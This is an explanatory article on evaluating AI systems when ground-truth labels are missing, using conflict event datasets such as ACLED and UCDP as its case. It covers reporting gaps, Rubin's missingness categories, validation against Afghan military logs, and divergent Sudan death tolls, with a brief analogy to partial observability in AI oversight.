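# Evaluating AI where ground-truth labels are missing and stakes are highest: conflict data and human oversight

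## What does it mean for labels to be missing where stakes are highest?

Developers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its outputs with labels, which are recorded answers such as "a deadly attack happened in this district this month". Ground truth is what actually happened, whether or not anyone recorded it. For many tasks, labels closely match the ground truth because anyone can check the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Labels may be wrong or missing where events are difficult or dangerous to observe, which is often where an AI system's wrong answer does the most harm.

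Armed conflict is the best-documented case of labels missing where stakes are highest. Governments, aid agencies and researchers use statistical models to forecast violence. They train and score those models on conflict event datasets, which list the date, place, actors and deaths for each violent incident. The datasets rely mostly on reports from news outlets and monitoring groups, so an attack that neither can reach gets no label.

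### Scoring a model against labels

Suppose a model decides whether to warn of an attack in each of 1,000 district-months (one district in one month). The dataset records an attack in 50 of them. The model issues 60 warnings, 40 of which match a recorded attack.

| | Attack recorded | No attack recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Model warned** | 40 | 20 |
| **Model did not warn** | 10 | 930 |

Precision is the share of a model's warnings that match real events, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real events that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model that warned everywhere would have perfect recall but 5% precision and an F1 of only about 0.1. Because attacks are rare, a model that never warned would be right in 950 cases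 out of 1,000, so researchers prefer these measures to plain accuracy.

Both definitions refer to real events, but the calculation can only use recorded ones. If one of the 20 apparent false alarms was for a village where gunmen killed people and nobody reported it, the model's prediction was correct but is still counted as a false alarm.

### Three datasets

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) is a non-profit organisation whose trained researchers code events by hand and publish them weekly. Its codebook covers battles, explosions, violence against civilians, riots, protests and some non-violent developments such as ceasefires. An event needs no minimum number of deaths to be included. The researchers use thousands of sources in over 75 languages, including newspapers, reports by international bodies and aid groups, local partner organisations and vetted social media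 accounts.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts more narrowly in its Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED). Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, defines an event as a use of armed force by an organised actor that directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. The event must also belong to a conflict, or to a campaign against civilians, that killed at least 25 people in at least one calendar year. Once it has, coders also include its events from years with fewer deaths. Long-term employees code the events, using software to help retrieve, filter and check material. They start with global newswires and the BBC's translations of local news, then add local media, reports by aid and human rights groups, truth commissions and social media. They say they aim to make the data comparable across countries and years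 rather than to give the fullest possible picture of any one war.

Algorithms code the events in GDELT, a database that Kalev Leetaru created and Google Jigsaw supports. According to the GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*, they scan broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages, sort events into more than 300 categories, from peace appeals to riots, and update the database every 15 minutes. One sentence can yield several records. In the project's example, a sentence about the United States criticising Russian troop movements in Crimea, where a clash had injured ten civilians, produces three records, one each for the criticism, the deployment and the violence against civilians.

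That speed comes with errors. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) describes automated systems that record a film that "bombed" as an attack, or count an old atrocity again when newspapers mark its anniversary. Miller, Kishi and colleagues curate hand-coded datasets and so have an interest in the comparison, but such errors are plausible for any program that relies on keywords and syntax. The supply of news also keeps growing, which raises event counts even if the number of real events doesn't change. The GDELT Project's *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (2016) therefore points users to files of total event counts by day and country, so that they can adjust for this growth.

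### How one attack drops out

*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes conflict data as the product of an information "supply chain". Suppose gunmen on motorcycles raid a village a day's walk from the nearest town, kill four people and burn the grain store.

First, a witness has to survive and tell someone outside. The village may have no phone signal, or the gunmen may have threatened to come back for anyone who talks. Demarest and Langer (2019) point out in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* that civil wars often begin in rural areas far from the centre of government, and that the violence and the damage it does to infrastructure can obstruct coverage.

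Then a reporter or monitor has to receive the news. There are few such people, and in some regions one organisation supplies much of what the outside world hears. ACLED's list of known data gaps includes a source in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo that went offline in November 2023 and had contributed to about a quarter of the country's recorded events.

Events can also be lost at the publication stage. A local radio station may broadcast the story in a language that few data projects cover and leave no text. A national editor may pass over four deaths in a distant province, and an international editor is even more likely to. In some countries the state suppresses such reports, and partisan outlets leave out violence by their own side, as Miller and colleagues note.

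UCDP's coders search newswires for words such as "killed", "died", "injured", "wounded" and "massacre", so they could miss a short report that gunmen torched a village and its residents fled. Coders also overlook events in the articles they read. Demarest and Langer cite a project on protests in Western Europe in which two coders worked through the same newspapers and both registered only around 60% of the events. In another project, which used United Nations reports on peacekeeping, independent coders agreed on 18% to 41% of the relevant events. Researchers still treat human coding as the standard when they test software. One program in Demarest and Langer's review reached 93% recall and 23% precision, measured against labels that people had chosen.

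Finally, a dataset's own rules can exclude or misplace an attack that was reported. UCDP counts violence against civilians only when a government or a group with an announced name commits it, so it excludes an attack by unknown gunmen. ACLED would record the same attack under "Unidentified Armed Group". If the report gives the province but not the village, UCDP's coders normally place the event at the province's central point, while ACLED's choose a natural feature that the report mentions or, failing that, the provincial capital. For a model that works at fine resolution, the attack is then missing from its true location and recorded where none took place. If the report names only the country, ACLED records a violent event only if its researchers can find a more precise location.

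An event's reporting probability is the chance that it enters the dataset, which is the product of the chances that it gets through each step. If 80% of the attacks that reached each of the five steps got through it (an invented figure, but not a pessimistic one), only about a third of all attacks would enter the dataset.

An attack that drops out of this chain is never recorded, which is a different problem from an attack recorded with a doubtful death toll. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two problems and estimates only the error in recorded events. Analysts can attach that uncertainty to an event's row in the dataset, which they can't do for an attack that has no row.

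### Why the gap looks like peace

Conflict event datasets record events, but they don't record whether a month without events was peaceful or had no observers. To train a forecaster, a researcher divides the map into districts or grid cells (commonly about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator), counts the events in each one for each month, and enters a zero where the dataset has none. A peaceful valley therefore gets the same zero as a valley that every reporter has fled. Death counts have a similar problem, because ACLED's coders enter 0 when a report does not mention any deaths.

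ACLED's list of gaps gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In June 2025 ACLED lost a partner that had contributed to about 65% of its events in Benin, mainly in the north. Recorded violence against civilians in Afghanistan fell from April 2025 because ACLED had not yet added one partner's data. In Somalia a new local network raised the weekly count by about 50% from June 2025. An analyst who plotted the raw counts could mistake the first two changes for calm and the third for an escalation. ACLED deserves credit for publishing the list, but its data has no column for coverage, so an analyst who sees only the data will not know about the gaps.

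Some conflict data shows zero events only because reports have not yet been added. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week and compared the versions. For the week of 17 June 2024, they found 445 events at the end of that month and 870 in December. Deadlier events appeared sooner, and events in more restrictive political environments tended to appear later. Researchers studying the past can solve this part of the problem by waiting, but waiting does not recover events that were never reported outside the village where they happened.

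### Three kinds of missingness

Whether an analyst can correct for missing labels depends on why they are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin gave the standard classification of these reasons in 1976. Let Y be what happened in a place in a given month, X be everything else on record about that place and month, and R be 1 if anyone recorded the label and 0 if not.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance that R = 1 is the same for every case, whatever X and Y are. A disk fault that wipes a random tenth of a coder's files would do this. The remaining files are a smaller but fair sample.
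- **Missing at random, given recorded features:** the chance that R = 1 varies with X, but among cases with the same X it does not vary with Y. In March 2025 ACLED lost a partner behind about 20% of its Nigerian events, notably in Zamfara, Katsina, Sokoto and Borno, because of cuts at USAID, the American aid agency. A budget decision in Washington presumably had nothing to do with which Nigerian villages gunmen attacked that month. State and date then account for the gap, and an analyst who knows the partner's earlier share in each state can scale the later counts up. (ACLED has since filled this gap through local networks.)
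- **Missing not at random:** the chance that R = 1 depends on Y itself, even among cases with the same X. Gunmen cut the phone line before a raid, or the raid drives out the only journalist, or the attack is too small for an editor to bother with. The label is missing because of what it would have been.

The name of the middle category, "missing at random", often misleads readers at first, because the missing labels can follow a strong pattern. The term means that the pattern depends only on recorded data.

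Rubin's scheme also assumes that the analyst can see which entries are missing. In conflict data, missing entries look like zeros, so handling even the milder kinds of gap requires outside information about who was watching where, which ACLED's list partly supplies. The recorded data alone can't show that a gap is of a milder kind, because testing this would require the missing values.

A bigger dataset does not correct the bias when labels are missing not at random. Suppose a region suffers 200 small attacks and 20 massacres in a decade, and that 30% of the small attacks and 90% of the massacres reach the dataset. The dataset will hold 60 small attacks and 18 massacres, so massacres will make up 23% of recorded attacks but only 9% of actual attacks. Ten such regions would yield 600 small attacks and 180 massacres. Massacres would still make up 23% of the records, and the margin of error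 around that wrong figure would be narrower.

An analyst cannot work out the true number of attacks from the records alone. We would expect 60 recorded attacks if 60 occurred and all were reported, if 200 occurred and each had a 30% chance of being reported, or if 600 occurred and each had a 10% chance. The data determine only the number of attacks multiplied by the reporting probability. To separate the two, the analyst needs an identifying assumption, which is a premise that the data cannot test but that the calculation requires.

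More sources help only if they cover different events. Miller and colleagues warn that additional international media mostly repeat reports of the same major events, whereas local outlets pick up smaller and more rural ones. When ACLED added a single outlet, Khit Thit Media, to its Myanmar data, the addition brought in over 15,000 events, which gives a sense of how much had been missing from a dataset that people were already using. The new outlet also has gaps in its coverage.

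The curators of these datasets face the same difficulty when they judge one another's work. ACLED researchers once assessed the validity of four conflict datasets, using their own dataset as the baseline. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg, 2025) objects that such a test needs reference data close to ground truth, which the researchers lacked. The objection holds, even though Öberg directs the Uppsala program and is not a neutral party.

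Like the forecaster's critics, people who supervise AI systems often have to judge a system without seeing everything it did or caused. They may see only its final report and some of its actions, a condition called partial observability. If they rate only what they see, any harm they don't see is left out of the rating, just as the unreported raid is left out of the table. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called selective labels, in which earlier decisions or observers determine which cases get labels.

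## Which violence goes unrecorded?

To find out which attacks a conflict dataset leaves out, researchers need a second record of the same war, compiled by people who did not rely on the news. Few such records exist. One of the most detailed comes from Afghanistan, where US and coalition forces logged incidents in an internal database, Significant Activities (SIGACTS), usually with GPS coordinates. WikiLeaks published more than 70,000 of these entries, covering over two years of the war. The political scientist Nils Weidmann has used them to check ACLED, UCDP's event dataset and international news coverage.

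### Afghanistan's military logs

Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better*, compared ACLED with the leaked logs for 2008 and 2009, keeping only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops. ACLED had 2,568 of these and the logs had 3,559. Other researchers had already shown that the two records agreed fairly well on which provinces were most violent over the whole period and which months were most violent nationwide. Weidmann tested whether they also agreed on place and time together. He divided the war into combinations of place and period at three levels of detail, and counted a combination as violent in a dataset if that dataset had at least one event there.

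| Place and period | Cases | Violent in ACLED | Violent in military logs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province, month | 816 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 0.68 |
| District, week | 41,392 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| 20 km cell, three days | 546,507 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.15 |

A correlation of 1 means the two records agree on every case, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. ACLED recorded an event in 429 of the 503 province-months with violence in the logs, a recall of 85% if the logs count as ground truth. For district-weeks, the figures in the table imply a recall of only about 27%. Forecasters usually use a 55-kilometre cell over a month, which falls somewhere between these two units. Vague locations in news reports could explain many mismatches at the level of 20-kilometre cells. Weidmann doubts that they explain the mismatches at the district level, because reports typically name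 the district.

The logs have gaps too. Most of the district-weeks that were violent in ACLED had no deadly clash in the logs. Weidmann later described the military data as containing almost all insurgent attacks. That is hard to reconcile with this result unless ACLED put many events in the wrong district or week. Soldiers log what they take part in or hear about, and they may have reasons to play down civilian deaths, although they did not write these entries for the public. The comparison shows how much the two records disagree, but it can't always show which one is wrong.

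Weidmann's next study compared individual events. As Weidmann explains in an article for the website Good Authority, it matched 1,077 deadly clashes in SIGACTS with the same clashes in a preliminary version of UCDP's dataset that drew only on news. The casualty counts agreed in about half of the pairs, and the media figures were not systematically too high or too low. Locations were less reliable, with only about half of the events lying within 15 kilometres of the position in the logs, and the error grew with distance from densely populated areas. Reported locations were more accurate for roadside bombs than for gun battles, perhaps because more people can safely look at the scene afterwards.

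These results describe only events that appear in both datasets, which Vesco and colleagues put at 53% of events. The matched pairs may also make media reports look more accurate than they are, because two reports are easier to match when they give a similar place and death toll. Any overlap figure, including the 53%, depends on how strictly someone matched the events, and researchers disagree about matching. In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Matching War Deaths Across Lists* (2019), on the blog War, Numbers and Human Losses, a blogger and Josh Dougherty of Iraq Body Count accuse three other researchers of very badly matching Iraq Body Count's list of violent deaths with SIGACTS, though Dougherty had a dataset to defend.

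*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) describes a third study, which checked which of the insurgent attacks in the military list had appeared in the international news. According to Vesco and colleagues, 28.5% of the deadly attacks in 2008 had appeared there. This is close to a direct measurement of a reporting probability, but only for international news. ACLED and UCDP also use local sources, so their reporting probabilities in Afghanistan were presumably higher.

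### The dispute over mobile phones

Weidmann's third study was partly a response to Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), who argued in *Technology and Collective Action* that mobile phones make organised violence in Africa more likely. Phones help rebel leaders coordinate distant units and stop members from leaving the risks to others. In many parts of Africa, they were also the first way to speak to anyone at a distance. Pierskalla and Hollenbach combined network coverage maps from the operators' trade association with UCDP's events on a grid of 55-kilometre cells, and found that cells with coverage were more likely to have violence.

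They used three designs to rule out other explanations. First, they compared cells while adjusting for other differences between them. Second, they used coverage predicted from regulatory quality and market competitiveness, so that the result could not come from violence affecting where operators built towers. Third, they followed the same cells over three years, which removes the influence of constant features such as terrain. The effect was positive in all three designs.

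None of these designs accounts for changes in reporting, though. A new tower lets rebels coordinate, but it also lets villagers call journalists. If only the calls to journalists increase, recorded violence still rises.

Weidmann tested this possibility with the Afghan attacks. Phone coverage predicted which attacks reached the international news. Among the reported attacks, phone coverage seemed to increase violence, but the effect disappeared in the military data. Better reporting can therefore make phones appear to affect violence when they don't. This doesn't establish that it did so in Africa, for which Weidmann had to use a more indirect test.

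That test assumes that news of an attack with 20 deaths gets out with or without phone coverage, whereas news of a raid that kills one person may depend on somebody's call. The analyst sorts events by death toll and estimates the effect of phone coverage repeatedly, each time on a slightly deadlier group. If phones only increase reporting, the effect should shrink as the attacks get deadlier, and in the African data it did.

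Hollenbach and Pierskalla, who did the original study, replied in "A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data" and its supplementary appendix (2017). They showed that the result depends on how the analyst sorts the events. UCDP gives a "best" and a "high" estimate of deaths for each event. Many events tie on the best estimate. In 2008, 161 had no deaths and 164 had one. Hollenbach and Pierskalla broke these ties at random, 250 times. The effect faded when they sorted by the high estimate but not by the best one. When they followed cells over three years, the effect on whether a cell had any violence grew with severity, which is the opposite of what reporting bias would produce.

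The severity test also works only if phones have the same real effect on small and large attacks, which neither side can check. If phones mainly help rebels mount large, coordinated attacks, the real effect grows with severity and could hide a reporting bias, whereas if they mainly help small bands set up ambushes, the effect would shrink as severity rises even without any bias. Because the result also changes with the choice of death estimate, the test provides little evidence for or against a reporting bias.

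Hollenbach and Pierskalla also tested for reporting bias using distance from the capital. They reasoned that reporters already cover the area around a capital, so reporting bias should make the phone effect larger far away from it. They estimated a smaller effect there instead, and took this as clear evidence against bias. But the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either of their models. They also admit that the prediction would reverse if phones improve reporting more in cities than in the countryside.

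Their simulations are more informative. They added invented events to cells that had neither phone coverage nor recorded violence, re-estimated the phone effect, and repeated this 1,000 times for each assumed amount of missing violence. They chose realistic amounts using Weidmann's Afghan result, which they treated as coverage raising the chance that an event is reported by about seven percentage points. Suppose that chance is 50% without coverage and 57% with it. Records for areas without coverage would then include 50/57, or 88%, of the events they would include with coverage. If the chances are 30% and 37%, the share is 81%.

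When 95% of events in areas without phones were recorded, the three-year model gave a positive effect in 99.8% of the simulations. This fell to 93% of simulations when 80% of events were recorded, and to 86% in the most extreme case, when 75% were recorded. When Hollenbach and Pierskalla placed the invented events completely at random, instead of putting more where other factors predicted violence, the figure for the most extreme case fell to 66%. The models that compared cells within a single year were much more robust and gave a positive effect in almost every simulation.

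Checking only that the effect stays positive is a weak test, because an effect that had shrunk almost to nothing would still pass. The simulations also show only how much bias the finding could withstand, not how much there was. Hollenbach and Pierskalla concede that if reporting in Africa was exactly like reporting in Afghanistan, bias could seriously threaten some of their models. With a gap of seven points, their most extreme case corresponds to a reporting probability of about 21% in places without phones. The dispute therefore depends largely on how likely an attack in a place without phones was to enter UCDP's African data, which neither side measured.

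Studies of other wars have found the opposite effect. Shapiro and Weidmann found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword* that mobile coverage reduced insurgent violence in Iraq. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* found that attacks in Afghanistan were 2 percentage points less likely in places with just enough coverage. Extra reporting can't explain these results, because it would push the estimates up. A more likely reason is that phones also let civilians inform on insurgents and let armies listen in. Pierskalla and Hollenbach knew of an early version of the Iraqi result and doubted that African governments could exploit phones as well. The evidence that phones increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that they increase violence.

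### Remote places and routine attacks

Remote places tend to lack reporters as well as phones. *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that the media cover populous areas more fully than remote ones and Western countries more fully than others. Some reported attacks are also recorded in less detail. UCDP's coders score how precisely they know the date and place of each event, and Vesco and colleagues cite evidence that this precision falls with distance from internet access. The effect on dates in Africa between 2008 and 2010 was very small, however, so poor communications may degrade the record less than the Afghan results suggest.

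*Unreported Realities* (Parkinson, 2023) gives some reasons for thin coverage, drawing on interviews with 15 journalists who had worked in the Middle East and Africa and on evidence about the news industry. Between 1998 and 2010, 18 American newspapers and two newspaper chains closed their overseas bureaus. At one point the *Washington Post*'s "bureau chief in Africa" was a single reporter in Nairobi. Danger also keeps journalists away. The news agency Agence France-Presse stopped sending staff to rebel-held parts of Syria, and it refused freelance work from those areas to avoid encouraging people to take the risk.

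According to ACLED, the only available accounts from remote Afghan provinces often come from the fighters. Insurgents and state forces have also intimidated journalists into avoiding sensitive subjects such as violence against civilians. Researchers compiling data on these areas may have to either use a partisan report or record nothing.

Parkinson warns against measuring the gap in coverage between city and countryside once and then applying the same correction everywhere. The number of reporters in a place depends on budgets, visas and front lines, yet scholars tend to assume that reporters neglect al-Hasaka relative to Damascus in the same way that they neglect Ninewa relative to Baghdad. Coverage also changes over time within a country. Mexican journalists, for example, have become less specific about organised crime as attacks on the press have increased, so a correction worked out for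 Mexico in 2011 could be wrong for 2021.

Small attacks are the other well-documented gap. Journalists told Shaver and colleagues that they hear of many more incidents than their outlets publish, and that an attack without deaths is much less likely to become a story. One who covered Burkina Faso said that attacks killing six or ten soldiers no longer made international headlines because they happened so often. If editors lose interest as attacks become routine, each attack becomes less likely to be reported as the war gets worse, and a model could classify a growing war as stable.

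Something similar happened in Kosovo. The Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade compiled the *Kosovo Memory Book*, a list of the war's dead that Vesco and colleagues describe as nearly complete. UCDP's monthly totals fell furthest short of that list between March and June 1999, when the killing was at its worst. This kind of gap is a particular problem for analysts, who usually expect more violence to bring more coverage.

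The identity of the dead also matters. Vesco and colleagues cite an analysis of UCDP's Afghan data for 2009, which found that the killing of a political figure was more likely to be recorded than the killing of unknown citizens. A journalist told Shaver and colleagues that the deaths of ten Iraqis would not have earned a story in the *New York Times* during the Iraq war. Another complained that international outlets paid much more attention to atrocities by Colombian guerrillas than to those by paramilitaries or government forces. A forecasting model trained on such reports could underestimate the danger from groups that editors neglect.

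News agencies photograph or film some incidents without writing about them. For one month from 23 May 2023, Shaver and colleagues tracked the Associated Press's coverage plans and found 65 relevant events, mostly protests and similar unrest. For 25 of them, the agency planned photographs or video but no written story. A dataset built from articles would miss these events unless another outlet wrote about them. The result concerns protests more than killings, but it shows that some gaps arise even when a journalist has reached the scene.

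### Governments, sources and expectations

Political systems influence which side's violence gets reported. During the Libyan revolution of 2010–2011, according to Vesco and colleagues' review, media in non-democracies ignored government atrocities and over-reported those by rebels. They also under-reported protests and other non-violent action by the regime's opponents. Media in democracies showed the opposite patterns. An analyst who used only one group of newspapers would get a distorted picture of who was killing civilians. Combining both might help, but only if their opposite errors were about the same size.

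The same review cites a study of terrorist incidents from 1985 to 1999 that linked under-reporting to autocracy and over-reporting to democracy. This evidence is weaker, because democracies might actually suffer more terrorism. Shaver and colleagues also describe governments going beyond censorship and using internet blackouts to cut journalists off from information, as probably happened in Iran in 2022.

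States sometimes disclose their own abuses. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg built a formal model of why a government might admit to killing civilians even though the admission can reduce its public support. In the model, the government has to consider that a non-governmental organisation may investigate. An increase in official admissions could therefore reflect a change in the chance of being found out, even if the number of killings stayed the same.

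Replacing newspapers with other sources changes the gaps without necessarily removing them. Davenport and Ball compared newspapers, human rights organisations and interviews on state repression in Guatemala. Vesco and colleagues report that each source gave a different picture, depending on the observer's goals, the kind of event and the political context, including how many human rights groups were active that year. In Syria, human rights groups documented violence more completely in areas that one side controlled, because they had a stronger presence there. In Iraq, journalists tended to miss low-intensity incidents, while military sources mostly recorded dead combatants and were less likely to include civilians. This gap in military records is another reason not to treat the Afghan military logs as ground truth, especially for attacks on civilians.

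Local media usually add events to a dataset, but their coverage has gaps and biases too. Shaver and colleagues cite a study of Egypt in which local outlets captured many more protests than existing datasets did, but still undercounted small protests outside the capital compared with activists' records. Local papers can also agree that an attack happened but disagree about who did it. Vesco and colleagues note that on the Indonesian island of Ambon, Christian and Muslim newspapers were each more likely to blame the other religious group.

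Expectations about a war can shape the record too. In South Sudan, 32 human rights advocates, aid workers and journalists, whose reports feed into ACLED and UCDP, gave interviews about how they work. Journalists and investigators there choose stories and incidents that fit the international view of what the war is about. Agencies then direct their monitors to the places and types of violence that match their priorities. The resulting data appear to confirm the view that guided the search, an example of selective labels.

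Parkinson's interviews also show commercial pressure on coverage. A wire reporter in sub-Saharan Africa got large online audiences only for stories that mentioned Donald Trump, and an editor then asked for as many mentions of him as possible. A freelancer sold an article on child marriage only after adding a tenuous link to al-Qaeda. Editors sometimes also relabelled the actors in a conflict. One BBC correspondent in the former Yugoslavia wrote of "Bosnian government forces" and had to argue with editors who preferred "Muslim forces". A coder working from the published text may then record an ethnic group as the actor where the reporter saw a government army.

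Parkinson concludes that nobody can predict the direction of these biases in general. Fifteen interviews can't show how often each bias occurs, and Parkinson did not compare the journalists' output with a list of real events. But the conclusion fits the studies that made that comparison, where the errors differed between wars and sometimes cancelled out.

### Over-reporting, and records that hold up

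Conflict data can also overcount violence. Miller and colleagues complain that analysts often worry only about missing events, when data projects also have to deal with too many reports. Several reporters may cover one attack, and agencies then translate and republish their articles, so an automated system can count the same deaths many times. Death tolls are especially prone to inflation because the warring sides have an interest in them. Vesco and colleagues summarize a comparison of almost 5,000 reports on the war in Ukraine, which found that each side overestimated the other's losses, while Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30%.

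Death counts can be wrong even when people code them carefully. UCDP's figures for Kosovo were too high in most months of 1998, because some entries covered several months of fighting and included deaths that other entries had already counted. Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's coders to estimate the likely true death tolls for recorded events. The coders expected undercounts for small events and, on average, a slight overcount for events with more than about 23,000 recorded deaths. These are expert judgements, and those about small events are hard to reconcile with the Afghan pairs, where Weidmann found no systematic undercount.

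The media record is reliable in some respects. UCDP is highly confident that most countries, such as Sweden and Norway, have little or no organised violence, so the doubtful zeros are mainly in countries at war. Danger to reporters does not always reduce coverage much either. One study in Vesco and colleagues' review found no strong relationship between news coverage and trends in civil war or the killing of journalists.

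Kosovo shows that a dataset can be badly incomplete and still useful. From January 1998 to June 1999, UCDP's best estimates add up to only about a third of the killings in the *Memory Book*. But they move in the right direction in all 17 month-to-month changes, and they rank the municipalities by violence almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. An analyst could have used them to see when and roughly where the war was getting worse, but not to estimate the death toll. Media coverage of Kosovo was unusually intense, however, and in wars with fewer reporters, recorded deaths may not track the actual violence as closely.

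Other work suggests that the gaps often do change conclusions. Shaver and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers reran the analyses from a large number of articles in leading economics and political science journals, replacing high-quality administrative records of violence with media-based data. Most of the original results disappeared. Missing events could explain this, but so could misplaced events and differences in what each record counts as violence.

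## Why do two datasets give such different death tolls for the same war?

The war in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. For 2025, ACLED recorded about 19,000 deaths from political violence and UCDP recorded more than 70,000. A forecast of 45,000 deaths would look far too high against ACLED's labels and far too low against UCDP's. Most of the gap comes from a single city. Deaths from hunger and disease don't explain it, because both projects aim to count only people killed directly by violence.

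### El Fasher under two sets of rules

The RSF captured El Fasher, in the Darfur region, in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. UN investigators later concluded that the killings there bore the hallmarks of genocide. Communications were down and aid agencies could not get in, so few reports of killings reached the outside world with a date, a place and the number of dead. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used survivors' reports, satellite imagery and other evidence to estimate that at least 60,000 people were killed there between late October and the end of December.

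UCDP accepted that estimate. Vesco, Öberg and three co-authors explain how in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). UCDP normally gives each attack its own row, but if a source reports only a total for a longer period or a wider area, the coders enter that total as a "summary" event. ACLED counts a death only if it can be linked to a specific incident. When its sources disagree about a toll, it uses the most conservative figure, and it describes its Sudan data as a minimum count.

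Suppose a UN report says that 500 people died in a town in March, and news reports describe three attacks there that killed 80 people in all. UCDP's coders would enter the three attacks and a summary event for the other 420 deaths. ACLED would normally record 80 deaths. If some newspapers said one attack killed 20 people and others said 35, ACLED would use 20, whereas UCDP would enter the figure it trusted more as its "best" estimate and could keep the other as its "low" or "high" estimate.

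Summary events include deaths that ACLED's rule excludes, but they give little detail about when and where people died, which forecasters need to know. They also make double counting easier, as in UCDP's figures for Kosovo in 1998.

ACLED makes an exception to its rule when a credible report documents many violent deaths but doesn't tie them to incidents. It may then distribute the toll across relevant events already in its data, which it calls "fatality splitting". It could have done this with Yale's estimate, but evidently did not do so in full, because its total for the whole country is less than a third of that estimate. So the gap also reflects a judgement about how far to trust one source.

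ACLED says its figures are lower than others mainly because the higher ones include indirect deaths, such as from starvation or a lack of medical care. That may be true of some totals for the whole war. AFP's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 200,000 dead, while ACLED's count was 52,904 in June 2026, according to the UK Home Office's *Sudan* (2026). But indirect deaths can't explain the gap in El Fasher, where the 60,000 are killings, or why *War-time mortality in Sudan* estimated more violent deaths in Khartoum State alone, over the war's first 14 months, than ACLED had recorded nationwide.

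Without El Fasher, UCDP's death toll may be lower than ACLED's. Subtracting 60,000 from UCDP's total leaves somewhat more than 10,000 other deaths in Sudan that year, compared with ACLED's total of 19,000. The comparison is rough because the UCDP figures are rounded and ACLED's total includes some deaths in El Fasher. Still, UCDP's higher total does not show that it records violence more completely across the country.

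UCDP took its figure for El Fasher from Yale, so the two figures also amount to one estimate. Even UCDP's high estimate of 75,000 reflects the upper end of Yale's assessment. Vesco, Öberg and their co-authors say that reports from Sudanese media, aid groups and UN agencies corroborate the figure. Those reports support the claim that a massacre took place, but the UN's published count is much lower. The Home Office reports that the UN human rights office counted at least 11,359 civilian deaths across Sudan between November 2024 and November 2025. More than 6,000 of these were in the first days after El Fasher fell, and the UN office had yet to verify them. The UN considered its count a significant underestimate, and CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* likewise puts the city's full toll "significantly higher" than 6,000. This evidence doesn't establish whether the city's true toll is closer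 to 20,000 or 60,000.

Even if ACLED and UCDP gave the same death toll, it could still be wrong, because they share sources, including the monitors in South Sudan whom Dawkins interviewed for *The problem of the missing dead* (2021). One monitor's mistake can enter both datasets.

### Turning one number into a range

UCDP's low and high estimates reflect what the sources reported and how the coders judged them, so they are not a margin of error. In about half of UCDP's records, the low estimate equals the best one. In about 1%, the high estimate is below the best one, which is a side effect of subtracting deaths from summary events.

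Vesco and colleagues built a model to supply a more realistic range. They published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2026, and their 2024 preprint sets out the method and the figures that follow.

They began by surveying 13 UCDP coders in May and June 2023. Each coder filled in a questionnaire without consulting colleagues. For each of 19 possible death counts, from 0 to 100,000, the coders estimated how likely the true toll was to fall within various intervals if UCDP had recorded that count. The questions covered UCDP's three types of violence, in countries with good and with bad information. For a recorded count of 13 deaths, one coder put a 64% chance on the true toll being exactly 13, 19% on 14 to 24 and 12% on 4 to 12.

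If a news report says that "many" people died, UCDP's rules require coders to enter 3, and for "dozens" they enter 24. Coders therefore know, as an outsider would not, that a recorded 3 can mean "3 or more", while a recorded 4 is more likely to mean 4.

Next, Vesco and colleagues looked for a curve that matched the coders' answers. The best fit combined a spike at the recorded number with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. (Hydrologists use the same curve for the largest flood of the year.) The spike is there because coders often think the recorded number is exactly right. In the Gumbel part, the chance that the true toll is at most x is

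exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ is the position of the peak and β sets the width. Its average is μ + 0.577β.

Two regressions then link the curve to the recorded toll y, so that the model also works for numbers that were not in the survey. Using natural logarithms,

log(μ + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933 × log(y + 1)

log β = −0.307 + 0.831 × log(y + 1).

A third regression sets the weight of the spike, which is about 47% for one recorded death and about 34% for 60,000. Because 0.933 and 0.831 are both less than 1, μ and β grow more slowly than the recorded toll. The upward correction therefore shrinks as a share of the toll, and for very large events it becomes a small downward one. The equations give these averages, leaving aside extra adjustments for special values such as 3 and 24:

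| Recorded deaths | Average plausible toll | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | +120% |
| 10 | 15 | +50% |
| 100 | 131 | +31% |
| 1,000 | 1,160 | +16% |
| 23,000 | 23,000 | 0% |
| 60,000 | 57,000 | −5% |

To estimate the toll of a whole war, the model draws one plausible toll for each event, adds them up, and repeats this 1,000 times. The result depends heavily on how the deaths are spread across events. Syria's recorded deaths from 2020 to 2022 came mostly from many small events, and the model's estimate was almost 60% above UCDP's total. In Ethiopia over the same years, a single entry accounted for 75,340 deaths. The model's average estimate was close to the recorded total, but it put the chance that the recorded total was at least 10,000 too low at about 10%, with a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

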